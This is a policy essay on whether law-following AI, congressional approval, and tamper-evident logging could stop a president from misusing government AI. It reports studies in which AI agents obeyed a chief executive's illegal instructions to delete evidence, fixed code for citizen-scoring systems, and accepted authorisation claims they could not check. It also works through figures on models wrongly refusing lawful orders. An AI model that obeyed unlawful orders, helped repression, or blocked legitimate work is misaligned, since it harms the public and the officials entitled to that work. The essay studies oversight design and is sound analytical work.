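The AI system itself might act as a check by refusing illegal orders. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents to obey the law even when the person they work for wants them to break it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of the proposal, explains that it borrows from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. It notes that an employee who commits a crime on the employer's instructions is still responsible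 for it, and that this rule keeps employers from profiting by harming others through their staff.

To refuse an unlawful order, a system must have the facts, find the relevant law and decide how sure it must be. The original memorandum would be easy to refuse because it states its unlawful purpose. For the fraud review, the model would have only names and loan files. Whether the review is illegal retaliation depends on the motive of somebody in the White House, which the model has no access to. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the related problem that many laws depend on intent, a concept that does not transfer easily to software. It adds that some actions are harmless when one person does them but harmful when AI does them at great speed and scale, so a system could obey every existing law and still do damage.

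Law-following AI restrains a president only if it does not rely on the executive branch's reading of the law. The most plausible alternative is its own prediction of what the courts would decide. Executive Order 14215, however, binds the employees who configure the system to the attorney general's reading. A model that treated the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions as settled law would have approved the CIA's interrogation methods in 2002. The Lawfare scholars also ask whether the Office of Legal Counsel needs reform, so that biased opinions cannot authorize harmful uses of AI.

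A model that predicts court rulings will sometimes be wrong. Suppose an agency gives it 100,000 instructions, 100 of them unlawful, and it refuses 90 per cent of the unlawful ones and 1 per cent of the lawful ones. It would refuse 90 unlawful instructions and 999 lawful ones, so about eleven in twelve refusals would be mistakes. If it refused only flagrantly illegal orders, the kind soldiers must refuse, it might refuse half the unlawful instructions and one in 10,000 lawful ones. It would then make 50 correct refusals and about ten mistaken ones, but it would probably allow the fraud review.

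These errors strengthen the objection that a model that refuses a president's orders usurps elected authority. Voters elected the president, not the private company that built the model. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) objects that Anthropic's "constitution", the document that describes how its Claude models should behave, gives Anthropic the final word. Abiri argues that publishing the document makes it transparent but does not give it democratic authority. In 2023, about 1,000 Americans helped Anthropic write principles for an AI, and these overlapped with the company's own by only about half.

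Supporters of law-following AI reasonably argue that a model that refuses to break a statute is also deferring to voters, because an elected Congress passed it. This argument is weaker where the law is unclear, because the model's interpretation then replaces the president's. A mistaken refusal causes some delay if a human official can still carry out the order and answer for it, but it amounts to a veto if no staff remain who could do the work. A sensible design would have the model refer orders of doubtful legality to a person the president cannot dismiss.

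A model's obedience to rules can also help a bad ruler. According to *Blind Refusal* (2026), language models decline to help people get around rules even when the rules are unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. Such a model might refuse the memorandum but also refuse to help a farmer evade an unlawful decree.

### Would today's models refuse?

Researchers have not yet measured how often models refuse unlawful orders from a real government, but some tests have measured something similar. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five leading models from March 2026 on 138 scenarios based on the methods of authoritarian governments, such as building a mass surveillance system. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80 per cent.

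Hall then gave the five models ordinary programming jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, in software that was obviously meant for repression. All five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, repaired a database that scored citizens' behaviour. This weakens the case for relying on a model to stop the memorandum, because most of the work at the loan agency would consist of such jobs.

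Dividing an order into small pieces may also make models less likely to refuse it. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 American and Chinese models requests for help with gaining power at someone else's expense. The models refused 41.3 per cent of the requests when a whole society would lose power, but only 13.8 per cent when the loser was an individual. Punishing 10,000 critics harms a society, but each loan officer's system would deal with one farmer at a time. The requests were brief, came from private users and did not mention unlawful means, so the percentages are weak evidence of how models would treat a president's order, though the difference between them is more informative.

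Models also differ greatly in how readily they obey illegal instructions. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a simulated company whose chief executive gives AI agents such instructions. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 obeyed in all ten runs, Grok 4 in half of them, and two versions of Claude in none. A president with several suppliers could therefore choose the most obedient model. A rule that every model used by government must follow the law would prevent this, but only Congress could keep a president from withdrawing it.

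Newer models do better on Hall's test. Anthropic now uses it to train and evaluate Claude, and Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 had improved. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the questions, so Hall wants to keep new scenarios secret. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, was more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not check. This weakness would matter a lot in government, where an aide could type that the attorney general had approved a search, whether or not that was true.

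Models sold to the armed forces may not follow the same rules as the public versions. Under its constitution, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But Abiri points out that the constitution covers only general-access models, and that Anthropic told TIME that models for the American military would not necessarily be trained on it. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built for military use because existing safety tests do not check whether models follow the legal and ethical rules for military operations.

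A government that holds a copy of a model's weights can also retrain it not to refuse. Hall concludes that a powerful official can always get around a model's guardrails, and that real limits have to come from outside the model. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, would at least require agents to show in tests that they obey the law, even when told not to, before they get government power.

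### Approval by Congress

Cullen O'Keefe, one of the Lawfare scholars, concedes that a law-following AI can still exploit loopholes, since using a loophole is legal by definition. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) therefore proposes that Congress ban AI from the government functions most prone to abuse unless Congress has approved the specific system. The ban would probably cover criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and military deployment at home.

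To get an exception, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its test results, its safeguards and the people allowed to use it. Congress could amend the proposal, add an expiry date or require regular reports before approving it by ordinary law. Narrow AI tools and testing would be exempt from the start. Employees who wilfully broke the ban, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

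Once the ban was law, the president's veto would not help him start using AI for these functions. He would need a majority in Congress, and gridlock would keep the ban in place. *Slaughter* poses little difficulty, because the ban limits what the executive may do and does not protect any official from dismissal. The ban would be hard to enact, however, because the president could veto it.

Enforcement is weaker because federal prosecutors answer to the president, who can also pardon employees and suppliers. An inspector would also have to confirm that an agency was running the system Congress approved. Forethought describes a technique that would help. Engineers compute a short digital fingerprint from the model's weights and keep copies of it in several safe places. Any change to the weights produces a different fingerprint. The filters and instructions around the model would need fingerprints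 too, since officials can change the model's behaviour by altering them.

O'Keefe's list would not stop the memorandum at the loan agency, because the list covers police and military functions, while the memorandum punishes critics through loans, grants and permits. O'Keefe would also leave many agencies entirely exempt so that the government can still work efficiently. Congress could extend the ban to any AI search that picks out named people for a penalty, but this would also ban a great deal of ordinary fraud control.

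O'Keefe considers Congress's own dysfunction the most compelling objection to having it review government AI. To help members judge each system, O'Keefe proposes a new office of technical experts with separate majority and minority staff. Even with that office, Congress could examine only a limited number of systems. The Senate confirms department heads but not most other appointees, and O'Keefe's argument for similar scrutiny of AI assumes that a few systems will do the work of whole departments. If each of twenty agencies ran its own system, Congress would have twenty proposals to study.

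### Many weak systems or a few strong ones

Dispersal has a serious drawback, because many small systems are harder to defend and inspect than a few large ones. Forethought acknowledges that centralising the development of advanced AI would have similar advantages, since a single project could spend more on safety and better protect its models from foreign spies. It still opposes centralisation unless other risks make it necessary, because a single project would have no rivals able to check it.

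Suppose that twenty small agency systems each have a 5 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year, while one well-defended central system has a 2 per cent chance. With separate systems, the chance of at least one breach is 64 per cent, and on average one agency loses its data each year. With the central system, the average is only 0.4 agencies, but in any breach all twenty lose everything. The central system has lower average losses as long as it is safer than a typical small one, but separate systems are better for avoiding a catastrophe.

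Oversight has a similar trade-off. Ten inspectors could examine one system thoroughly, but with twenty systems there would be only one inspector for every two. With a single system, though, a president would need to obstruct inspectors only once to keep them out.

Rules for government AI also slow its adoption. Forethought treats this as a real drawback, since a democracy has to survive foreign competition as well as its own leaders, and prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly.

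### Logs that someone else can check

Logging might allow a small staff to watch many separate systems. Forethought wants a legal duty to log all government use of AI, with the logs treated as federal records. It also wants automatic alerts to go to a court or congressional committee when a system behaves suspiciously. Other AI systems could search the logs and raise the alerts. The Lawfare scholars ask whether government AI could report to committees in real time or comply with subpoenas and court orders automatically, which would avoid the years of delay Congress has faced when demanding documents.

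A log that the agency controls is only as reliable as the agency, but the fingerprint technique can make it hard to falsify. Each entry would include the fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry would alter every later fingerprint. If the agency sent the latest fingerprint to GAO every evening, it could not change earlier entries undetected. GAO would hold only a short string of characters, with no names or secrets. This avoids creating a central store of full logs, which would itself be a joined record of everybody the government had searched for.

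A president could still withhold the log by claiming executive privilege, and a court would have to decide. GAO is allowed to keep the fingerprints because doing so informs Congress without carrying out any law. If Congress required the logs by statute, a president could not lawfully cancel them. But he could have the search done outside the logged systems, on a server like the one DOGE's team used at Social Security.
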